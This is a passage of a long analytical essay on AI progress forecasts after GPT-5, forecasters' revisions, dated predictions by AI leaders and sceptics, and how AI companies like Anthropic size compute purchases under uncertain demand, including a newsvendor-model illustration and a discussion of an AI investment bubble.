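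Two days after the disappointing launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete also reports that the Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, on why people were focusing more on applications than on AGI. The newspaper left out the rest of his statement, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly, and updated the article after he complained.

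METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In his piece *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford reports that he had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. GPT-5's score on FrontierMath was also in line with the trend. Wildeford kept his median date for AGI at 2033.

In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. GPT-4 took 34 months to arrive and GPT-5 took 29, so the time horizon doubled every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second. That difference is too small to mean much, but it doesn't support the claim in Obsolete that a similar pair of figures is a sign of a relative slowdown.

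By this measure, Altman's 2024 forecast was about right, and Tangermann was wrong to say that a similar promise from Altman in February 2025 "couldn't be further from the truth". A defender of Tangermann's verdict could argue that equal numbers of doublings needn't be equally useful. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, so the models that followed it became useful for many things at once.

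### A small step or a large one

People tend to compare a new model with the best one they could already use. For GPT-5, that was often OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier.

| Measure | Earlier model | Earlier score | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | o3 | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing | o3 | 87.65 | 90.30 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | o3 | 147 | 150 |
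| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-4 | About 125 | 150 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.8% | 65% |
| METR's 50% time horizon | GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The gains look minor compared with o3 and enormous compared with GPT-4, but the rate of improvement is similar in both comparisons. The gain on the Epoch index was three points in just under four months over o3, and 25 points in 29 months over GPT-4. Both work out to about 10 points a year. The match is partly luck, because the scores are uncertain by several points, but it shows why the size of a gain means little without the time it took.

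Scores also don't measure some of GPT-5's improvements over o3. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 did better than o3 on one coding test while writing 22% less text and using tools 45% less often.

Saturation also made GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 look worse next to GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked New Scientist's reporter which benchmarks showed a smaller leap, one of the two examples was HumanEval, a coding test. GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5 gained only 26 points, compared with GPT-4's 67, but the most it could have gained was 33, and it eliminated four-fifths of the remaining errors.

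GPT-5's name also set expectations. Evans (2025), in *17 August 2025*, blames the backlash on Altman's earlier talk and on OpenAI's decision to call the model 5 rather than something like 4.6. Wildeford thinks the number would have suited o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, better. If OpenAI had given it to o1, the same models released on the same dates would probably have looked like a great leap followed by a routine update.

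It was unusually easy for GPT-4 to impress people. ChatGPT had introduced most of them to technology that was already almost a year old, and OpenAI had a far better model waiting. Since then, competitors have released models almost as soon as they finish training them, so each improvement is smaller. If models gain 24 points a year on a benchmark over eight releases, each release adds only three on average. Sam Altman's policy of releasing models in stages may avoid sudden shocks, but it also lets people overlook how much has changed over a year or two.

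### Which model people have used

People can also compare the same new model with different earlier ones. Wildeford estimates that about 98% of ChatGPT's users didn't pay for it. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* that the launch gave these nonpaying users their first access to one of OpenAI's reasoning models, although Wildeford found that the free version didn't seem to do extended reasoning. One would expect people who had used only GPT-4o to be more impressed than subscribers who already had o3, but many of the angriest users were attached to GPT-4o's personality and weren't judging intelligence.

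A clearer example is the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt "this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that tens of thousands of programmers reacted similarly that December, mainly to Claude Opus 4.5.

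Wiblin's explanation is that models had become reliable enough at each step for programmers to save time by handing over a whole task. On that account, steady improvement felt sudden to people who used models for long tasks, while people who asked a chatbot short questions would hardly have noticed it.

This evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that experience changes forecasts. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to pay for the best models, so a survey might find that heavy users give earlier dates even if using the models had no effect. Karpathy's case avoids this problem because it compares the same person before and after, but people who change their minds dramatically attract the most attention, so his case may be unusual. A better test would randomly assign people newer or older models for a few weeks and then ask for their forecasts. One of METR's pilot studies of productivity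 already randomly assigned people a newer or older Claude model, though only for eight hours.

### Greenblatt revises twice

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research follows the measurements closely and still made two large revisions within eight months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

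At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw good arguments for a very fast year, in which companies would greatly expand reinforcement learning and the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. The horizon was still doubling faster than usual, about every 135 days compared with a historical 210, but a single jump when o3 came out could explain that. Greenblatt therefore gave less weight to the fastest scenarios. Wildeford concluded that GPT-5 had ruled out explosive gains from reinforcement learning. Both forecasters' central dates stayed near 2033, though for different milestones.

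A reader asked whether this was too big a reaction to a model that OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than impressive. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that the revision "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the launch was a good occasion to write up what he had learned that year.

In early 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) made the second revision, raising the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to about 26%. Greenblatt gave 30% for a slightly weaker milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to AI from 2020. The probability of full automation had fallen from 25% to about 15% and then returned to roughly its original level. But more than a year had passed, so the same probability now implied faster progress.

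Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten Greenblatt's expectations. Greenblatt didn't consider that alone much reason to revise them, because some models are bound to be unusually large jumps. Then Claude Opus 4.6 also beat Greenblatt's expectations. Greenblatt had also set agents to work on two huge programming projects, and they did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work, though the code was low-quality.

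Greenblatt also reported underestimating models on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected their 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas it seemed to be about 20 times as long. An agent can write tests for such work and keep fixing its mistakes until the tests pass. But models' judgment was still poor, and it was improving more slowly than their other abilities.

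### How much should one release count?

A single release is very weak evidence of how fast AI is improving. METR's range for GPT-5's time horizon was 1 to 4.5 hours, about one doubling either side of its estimate. Suppose one forecaster expects the time horizon to double every seven months and another expects it to double every four. Their forecasts differ by less than half a doubling after four months, and take more than nine months to differ by a whole one. A model released a few months after the last therefore can't show which forecaster is right. Estimates for older models can also change, and when METR revised them in January 2026, the changes came mainly from new tasks and random variation between runs.

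Several surprises deserve more weight than one. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and thinks a release is 1.5 times as likely to beat expectations if it has. One such release raises the chance to 27%, and three raise it to 46%. This assumes the surprises are independent, but surprises from two models released by the same company a few months apart are not. Greenblatt's reaction to Opus 4.6 seems reasonable partly because OpenAI's models were also doing better than expected, and partly because the tests on large projects were a separate kind of evidence.

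Releases that match expectations are also informative because, as one of Wildeford's readers pointed out, they should make a forecaster more certain. Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the mean later than the median. Greater certainty narrows the range and brings the two closer together, so a model that is exactly on trend can be a reason to move the median slightly later.

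A single release can matter a great deal to someone who has said that models can't do something, because one working agent is enough to refute the claim that agents don't work. Showing that progress has doubled in speed takes many releases.

### Predictions with dates on them

Leaders' and sceptics' public claims can be checked in the same way. The table gives quotation marks only to exact words.

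| Who, and when | Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, March 2024 | Gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 will be "the same as between 4 and 3" | GPT-5's release | About right on time horizon |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Wrong, perhaps narrowly |
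| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | About March 2026 | Wrong |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Undecided |
| New Scientist, August 2025 | "AI progress is slowing down" | None | Wrong |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents need another decade | About 2035 | Withdrawn after two months |
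| Greenblatt, late 2025 | Trend takes the 80% time horizon to 3 hours | End of 2026 | Reached by May |

AI Forecast Ledger marks Musk's prediction, Altman's prediction about agents and Amodei's 90% prediction as missed. Musk's has no agreed test, but it failed on any reading that includes ordinary work, because the best models still couldn't do Epoch AI's office tasks to an employee's standard in late 2026. Altman's is a closer call because, by Wiblin's account, people found agents too unreliable to use in October 2025 but were handing them substantial projects by December.

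Amodei's predictions about code were too early even for Anthropic, Amodei's own company. Wiblin reports that AI was writing 80% of Anthropic's code in mid-2026, nine months after the date by which Amodei had predicted 90%. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of progress. In autumn 2025, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, yet staff estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

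#### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's prediction is the most important one still open. For it to come true, an AI system must have intellectual ability at least equal to that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei adds in an essay that such a system can write extremely good novels and work on its own for days or weeks, as a smart employee would. Greenblatt proposed counting the prediction as false if AI plainly couldn't automate AI research, or most remote white-collar work, by July 2027. It is unclear how confident Anthropic was, because its statements range from "we expect" to "could". Greenblatt assumed Anthropic was about 50% confident, and put the probability at 6% himself.

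Greenblatt made the prediction testable earlier by working out what should happen along the way. AI would make research engineers about five times as productive by September 2026 and fully automate their work by December. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of four times, and they later informally estimated about 12 times, but nobody has reported full automation. AI has proved famous open theorems, which meets the mathematical part of the description, but it still falls short on everyday work that needs judgment. Greenblatt's 6% now looks too low because it predates the models behind the second revision, though a system that arrived in late 2027 would still miss the date.

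#### Sceptics' predictions

New Scientist's claim was clearly wrong. The record score on the Epoch index rose from GPT-5's 150 to 174 in the next 15 months. That gain was almost as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and took half the time. The Conversation (2025) suggested that GPT-5 "might" bring an end to ever more complicated models. The word "might" makes this hard to prove wrong, but OpenAI's pretraining has improved faster since then.

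Patel (2025) argued in June that large companies were slow to transform their work because it was hard to get normal human-like labour out of language models, not because their management was stodgy. Patel's main reason was that the models couldn't learn on the job. Wiblin notes that useful agents arrived six months later without any visible progress on that problem. Being unable to learn on the job evidently didn't prevent models from being useful coding agents, though it could still prevent them from replacing a whole employee.

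Counting failed forecasts will favour sceptics for years, whoever is right. A forecast of a breakthrough by 2025 can be proved wrong by 2026, but a forecast that human-level AI is at least a decade away can be proved wrong early only if human-level AI arrives sooner. AI Forecast Ledger lists one such forecast, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, as pending. Claims that AI is hitting a wall often set no date by which they can be checked.

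### Sales talk or inside knowledge?

Company leaders have obvious reasons to sound optimistic. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion and, Goldman notes, was reportedly discussing a share sale at $500 billion. Pique Newsmagazine's launch-day report says OpenAI was trying to raise huge sums, partly for chips and data centres. Meta had recently hired away several of OpenAI's leading scientists, and a leader who says AGI is close gives the remaining scientists a reason to stay.

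The desire to sell is probably not the whole explanation, though, since Altman told reporters a week after the launch that investors were overexcited about AI. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a statement, cited by Wiblin, calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. Employees who only wanted the share price to rise would have little reason to ask for tools to slow the work down, although the statement can also be read as an advertisement for how powerful their products are. Brundage still described progress as very rapid after leaving OpenAI, but this is only weak evidence of a disinterested view because former employees may own shares.

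Company leaders see some developments before outsiders do. In a March 2024 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted a "new paradigm" for models that think for longer about harder problems, though he said OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to do it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September.

But company leaders see new models only months before outsiders do, and their dates for AGI are decades earlier than the LEAP panel's. If they assume the same trend, someone who sees each model six months early should give a date that differs from an outsider's by at most six months. The rest of the gap must come from a different view of the trend, or of what remains to be done after models get better at today's tests. Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee good short-term forecasts either. Amodei could see how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing and still misjudged the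 next six months, and OpenAI's researchers hadn't expected their system's Navier–Stokes proof.

Money and access also can't explain why leaders disagree with each other. Like Amodei, Demis Hassabis runs a leading AI laboratory and sees its unreleased models, but he has given dates at least three years later than Amodei's. People who already believed that AGI was close may also have been more likely to found AI companies, which would make leaders optimistic even if they were sincere.

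Company leaders are probably most worth listening to when they describe a model that already exists. Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. This claim helped the company's case for spending more on data centres, but outsiders could check it fairly soon. By December, OpenAI's best public score on the Epoch index had risen from 150 to 155, which is consistent with what Altman said but doesn't prove that the higher-scoring models were the ones he meant.

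## What does the disagreement do to investment?

A company buying compute has to order a definite amount, even when forecasters give only a range of dates. Because a data centre takes one to two years to build or reserve, the company has to order before anyone has trained the models that will run there or knows what customers will pay for them. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away, and if it orders too much, it owes money for machines that earn nothing.

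### A trillion-dollar order

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why the company wasn't buying far more compute, given that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners by early 2027. Amodei replied that he was more certain about the technology than about the revenue. He was 90% confident of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three. But trillions of dollars in revenue might take another one or two years, or conceivably five, because even a drug invented by a genius has to go through trials, manufacturing and approval.

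Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore have ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Such contracts run for years, so Amodei put the total commitment at $5 trillion over five years. He said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

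That last claim assumes an order with no margin for error, because the compute alone would cost as much as the company hopes to earn. Later in the interview, Amodei described a more profitable business that spends $100 billion on compute, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and uses the other half to train its next model. At those proportions, $1 trillion of revenue requires about $667 billion of compute. The table compares the two orders, counting only compute costs.

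| What happens to growth | Annual revenue, end of 2027 | After paying for $1 trillion of compute | After paying for $667 billion of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, as hoped | $1,000 billion | 0 | +$333 billion |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | −$200 billion | +$133 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | −$750 billion | −$417 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | −$900 billion | −$567 billion |

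With the smaller order, Anthropic would survive the $800 billion case comfortably, but it would still be ruined if growth came a year late or was fivefold a year. The long wait between order and delivery makes this risk much worse, because forecasts of fivefold and tenfold annual growth differ by a factor of two after one year and four after two.

Patel objected that if the geniuses existed, they could found their own companies or do AI research, so the compute would be worth having whether or not banks and drug companies bought any. He suggested that Amodei was behaving like someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei denied this and said it was hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030. Patel is probably right that the compute would be valuable, but a company has to pay for it every month, and research brings in no revenue until it leads to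 something customers buy. A company can therefore be confident about capabilities and still order a moderate amount of compute, which makes its spending a poor guide to when it expects AGI.

Amodei said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors and accepted that it might run short. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, notes that the company had announced $50 billion of American data centres the previous November, while Amazon planned to invest $200 billion in 2026.

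### Anthropic runs short

Anthropic ran short within weeks. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes Amodei telling developers in May that the company had planned for anything up to tenfold growth, "and yet we saw 80x". The 80 is an annualised rate for the first quarter, so the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is wrong. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling each quarter (80^(1/4) ≈ 3), while growing tenfold means multiplying by about 1.8. After three months, demand was about 1.7 times the most Anthropic had planned for.

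Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that customers complained about strict usage limits on Claude Code and about worse performance, and that some said they had cancelled. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* asked whether a shortage of computing power had led Anthropic to make Claude worse. Anthropic blamed three bugs for the drop in quality, but Amodei confirmed the shortage. In May Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI, and gained 220,000 chips within the month.

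Growth then slowed, with third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate revenue would still grow 4.4-fold in a year, but someone extending the first quarter's trend would have been wrong by a factor of about two within one quarter. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Growth picked up again in October, and annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of the month, up $10 billion since September, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

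Over the year, revenue has grown faster than the tenfold pace that Amodei was unwilling to bet on. Tenfold growth from $10 billion in January would give $26 billion by the end of May and $68 billion by the end of October. Fortune (2026) puts actual revenue in May at $47 billion. Reaching $100 billion by the end of December would take growth of 11% a month, and revenue grew 14% in October.

The contracts Amodei turned down would have started at the end of 2027, and nobody knows what revenue will be then, so it would be unfair to conclude that he should have ordered the trillion. A company that never runs short of machines is paying for a lot of idle ones, so a shortage doesn't prove that Anthropic planned badly.

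Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments have since reached $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, an annual rate of about $22 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, it wouldn't cover the average annual payments due through 2030.

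Most of Anthropic's customers have not made a matching commitment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. It warns in its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

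### How much to buy when nobody knows the demand

Economists and engineers study this choice as the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the profit lost on each unit the seller is short, and Co the cost of each unit left over. Suppose the seller has already ordered enough to meet demand with probability F and is considering one more paper. With probability 1 − F someone will want it and the seller gains Cu. With probability F nobody will, and the seller loses Co. The extra paper is worth buying as long as (1 − F) × Cu is greater than F × Co, so the seller should stop at

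F = Cu / (Cu + Co).

In Amodei's sketch, $50 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue, or $3 per dollar of compute. A company therefore loses $2 of profit for each dollar of compute it is short and wastes $1 for each dollar it has in excess. Its best order covers demand up to the 2/(2 + 1), or 67th, percentile, so it would choose to run short a third of the time.

In this illustration with invented figures, two companies forecast demand, measured by the cost of the compute needed to serve it. Both forecasts are lognormal with a median of $100 billion, but the surer company's has a log standard deviation of 0.5 and the other's has 1.0.

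| | Log standard deviation 0.5 | Log standard deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th to 90th percentile of demand | $53–190 billion | $28–360 billion |
| Best order | $124 billion | $154 billion |
| Average profit | $161 billion | $141 billion |
| Result at 10th-percentile demand | $34 billion profit | About $70 billion loss |
| Chance of a loss | 4% | 25% |

The best order for each company, in billions of dollars, is 100 × e^(0.43σ), where σ is the log standard deviation and 0.43 is the value that two-thirds of a standard normal distribution falls below. If demand is at the 10th percentile, the more certain company pays $124 billion for compute, serves $52.7 billion of demand, and takes in three times that, or $158 billion. The less certain company pays $154 billion and takes in $83 billion.

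A company that knows less about future demand should buy more machines than one that knows more, if it cares only about average profit. Missing a huge market would cost it more than idle machines would, and its wider range of forecasts gives a huge market a higher probability. It also takes a far larger risk of disaster.

A curve nearer the wider one seems reasonable. The AI Digest's respondents forecast revenue one year ahead, and actual revenue was 1.9 times their forecast. On the narrower curve, a result that far above the forecast is at about the 90th percentile, and orders for data centres rely on forecasts up to two years ahead.

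The best order also depends on what counts as the cost of serving a customer. Kahn reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 of revenue per dollar spent. On the wider curve, that ratio would justify ordering up to the 85th percentile, or $285 billion. But Anthropic spent far more on compute for research and training. If research has to grow along with sales, the relevant cost is the company's total compute bill. Forlini's figures for the second quarter give only about $2 of revenue per dollar of that bill, which lowers the best order to the 52nd percentile, or $104 billion. Two finance directors with the same forecast could therefore disagree by a factor of nearly three about how much to buy.

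Unused compute also keeps some of its value, unlike an unsold newspaper. Amodei points out that if demand falls short, a company can use the spare machines to train better models. If research makes each unused dollar of compute worth 40 cents, Co falls to 60 cents and the best order rises to the 77th percentile. A company can also rent out its spare machines, as Musk's did, or negotiate the right to end a contract early. According to inter.capital, either side can leave Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, at 90 days' notice. Leaving early would cost Anthropic three more months of payments, about $3.75 billion, instead of as much as $45 billion over the full term.

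These remedies work best when only one company has misjudged demand. Anthropic found 220,000 chips within a month because another company had more than it needed. If the whole industry overestimates demand, every company will be trying to rent out spare machines at once.

### When the company can't afford to be wrong

The newsvendor rule gives a dollar lost the same weight as a dollar gained. That works for a newspaper seller, who can lose a little one day and make it back the next, but an AI company that goes bankrupt has no chance to make back its losses.

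Suppose both companies in the illustration can survive a loss of $20 billion and insist on surviving the 10th-percentile case. The more certain company can still order $124 billion, since it makes money even in that case. The less certain one takes in only $83 billion, so it can order at most $103 billion. Uncertainty therefore makes it buy less than its rival, whereas under the simple rule it would buy more.

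Cutting the order from $154 billion to $103 billion lowers average profit only from about $141 billion to $130 billion, but it shrinks the bad-case loss from about $70 billion to $20 billion. Given these figures, Amodei's choice to give up the most extreme growth makes sense even for someone who thinks that growth is quite likely.

Debt tightens the limit, mainly because the company has to keep paying when revenue is late. Interest alone makes little difference. If financing adds 10% to the cost of compute, the best order in the unlimited case falls only from $154 billion to $141 billion. Lenders also don't share in a spectacular success, so an optimistic forecast with a long lower tail can be good for a company's shares but bad for its bonds. A lender who charges 10% for a year and would lose half the loan in a default breaks even, before its own costs, when the chance of default is one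 in six. Shareholders might accept worse odds than that for a chance at the upper end of the curve.

Anthropic has bought itself room for error by raising money. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October, and it raised another $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, that would pay the average compute bill for about two years with no revenue at all. (The commitments probably rise over time, so the money would last longer at first and run down faster later.)

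### What the largest companies are spending

The four largest American spenders on data centres have even more room. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their capital spending, most of which goes on data centres and the machines inside them.

| Company | Expected 2026 spending, in January | Expected 2026 spending, in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
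| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (an estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. All of them expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

None of this spending requires believing that AGI is imminent. Fitzgerald counted how often the companies mentioned superintelligence when reporting their results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. Amazon defended its plans by saying that its cloud business, which rents computers to other companies, could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. That would roughly double it, whereas Amodei was considering a hundredfold increase over the same length of time. Someone sceptical about AGI could believe Amazon's forecast and approve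 the spending.

But the four companies have less cash left over. Their combined free cash flow, which is what remains after running costs and investments, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta, while Microsoft did better. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening gap between companies that can pay for AI out of their earnings and those that increasingly have to borrow or sell shares.

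The companies' bets also depend on each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, sell it compute, buy its models and compete with it. Kahn reports that Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to those three and SpaceX's AI business. If Anthropic has overestimated its own growth, some of the cloud companies' expected revenue will disappear, so their forecasts don't independently confirm Anthropic's.

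### The day Nvidia fell

Investors can lose confidence in AI spending while still believing in the technology. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell by about 17%. This wiped out nearly $600 billion of its market value, at the time the largest one-day loss in history.

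If anything, R1 suggested that strong models would arrive sooner and in more places. But Ma (2026) recalls in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* that it made investors doubt that companies needed to spend so much. If a lab could train a good model with far fewer chips, Nvidia might sell fewer, and American labs might have to cut their prices to match a cheap competitor.

Optimists replied that cheaper AI would attract more use. But if each task needs a tenth of the compute, total demand for compute, and so for Nvidia's chips, rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. Events have so far favoured the optimists, since spending has grown enormously and Nvidia's value later passed $5 trillion. Meta expects the cost of running its Muse agent to fall by more than 90% within a year, and still plans to increase its spending. But chip purchases show only that companies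 expect demand, and the profits could still disappoint.

### Four separate doubts

A falling share price doesn't show what investors are worried about. They might doubt that models will keep improving, that customers will pay for the improvement, that any one company will keep those customers, or that data centres will have enough electricity.

Doubt about capabilities lowers the whole demand curve. If that doubt had been right, it would have justified ordering less in 2025, but models have improved faster than most forecasters expected. If progress slowed now, demand for today's models would remain. The slowdown would mainly remove the upper part of the curve, where AI does whole jobs, and that demand justifies the largest orders.

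Doubt about revenue is mainly about when it will arrive. Amodei's own uncertainty was about timing, and a company that misjudges the timing can go bankrupt even if its view of the technology is exactly right.

Progress in AI can hurt a company by strengthening its competitors. Mowshowitz partly attributes Anthropic's weaker summer to how impressive OpenAI's Astra was, so progress in AI may have slowed Anthropic's growth. Price cuts can also reduce how much compute a company should order, even if no customer leaves. In the illustration, if a dollar of compute supported $2 of revenue instead of $3, the best order would fall from the 67th percentile to the 50th, and the less sure company would order $100 billion instead of $154 billion. Anthropic's prospectus lists lower prices as a risk.

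Power supply limits what anyone can build, however good the models are. Amodei estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the amount added was roughly tripling each year, which would mean adding about 300 gigawatts in 2029. The United States uses 450 to 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. It is hard to see how the industry could add more than half of that in a single year, even with data centres spread around the world. Shortages have already had a small effect on spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, not because it wanted less capacity or had lost faith in AI.

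### Is it a bubble?

The argument intensified again in October 2026, when shares in CoreWeave, a company that borrows heavily to rent out AI chips, fell sharply and the price of insuring its debt against default rose. Interest rates were also climbing, and Ma reports that bond yields had reached their highest level in more than 20 years.

The pessimists' best evidence is about revenue. The research firm Gartner estimated that owners of AI data centres need to earn $8.5 trillion by the end of 2030 to cover their investment and financing costs and make a 12% return. Amodei's slowest plausible scenario has revenue in the low hundreds of billions by 2028 and in the trillions by 2030. If "low hundreds of billions" means $300 billion, and revenue is no higher in 2026 or 2027, the total for the three years would be at most $900 billion. The owners would then need to earn at least $7.6 trillion in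 2029 and 2030. So many investors could lose money even if Amodei is roughly right about the technology.

That comparison is rough, because Gartner's data-centre owners and Amodei's AI industry don't earn exactly the same revenue. The $8.5 trillion could also fall, because companies that saw revenue lagging would presumably build less and then need to earn less. But existing contracts limit how quickly they could cut back. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

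The optimists point to current demand. Miller's *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, whereas one would expect empty order books in the last stage of a bubble. Anthropic was also close to breaking even, with a profit on an adjusted measure that leaves out some costs but an operating loss of $567 million. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company's backlog of orders would more than cover its debts, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said CoreWeave needed no rescue. Neither executive is neutral, because Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips.

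Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, gave a different reason for calm. Investors had worried about one sign of trouble after another for three years, and each time the market had gone on to new highs. But a bubble with a 20% chance of bursting each year would last three years about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), so three years of false alarms should only halve the odds that there is a bubble. Greenhaus was more worried about debt, and thought that rising interest rates would expose the most speculative companies first.

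In November investors seemed to draw the same distinction between companies. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows. A first-day rise partly reflects how low the company and its banks set the price, so it is better evidence of demand for the shares than of the accuracy of Anthropic's forecasts.

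Much of the dispute is about how long investors can wait. Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last from seven to 40. If the cost is spread evenly over those lifetimes and demand for all of it arrives two years late, Google would lose a third of the value of the equipment and between 5% and 29% of the value of the buildings, or roughly a quarter to a third of the total. The true loss could be larger, since newer chips would make the idle ones less valuable. Google could probably absorb that, but a company that had borrowed the money might fail before the demand arrived.

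## How can governments and organisations plan when forecasts disagree?

AI companies decide a year or two ahead how much compute to buy, but the electricity companies that supply their data centres have to plan much further ahead. A large gas power plant takes about four years to plan and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). An electricity company has to estimate now how much power AI will need in the 2030s, and if it guesses wrong, its ordinary customers may have to pay.

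The median expert on LEAP's panel expects AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030, up from an estimated 1% in 2024. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave a median forecast of 5% or less and a quarter gave 10% or more. The typical expert also saw a one-in-four chance that the figure would be 4.5% or less, and the same chance that it would be 12% or more.

### Why planning for 7% fails

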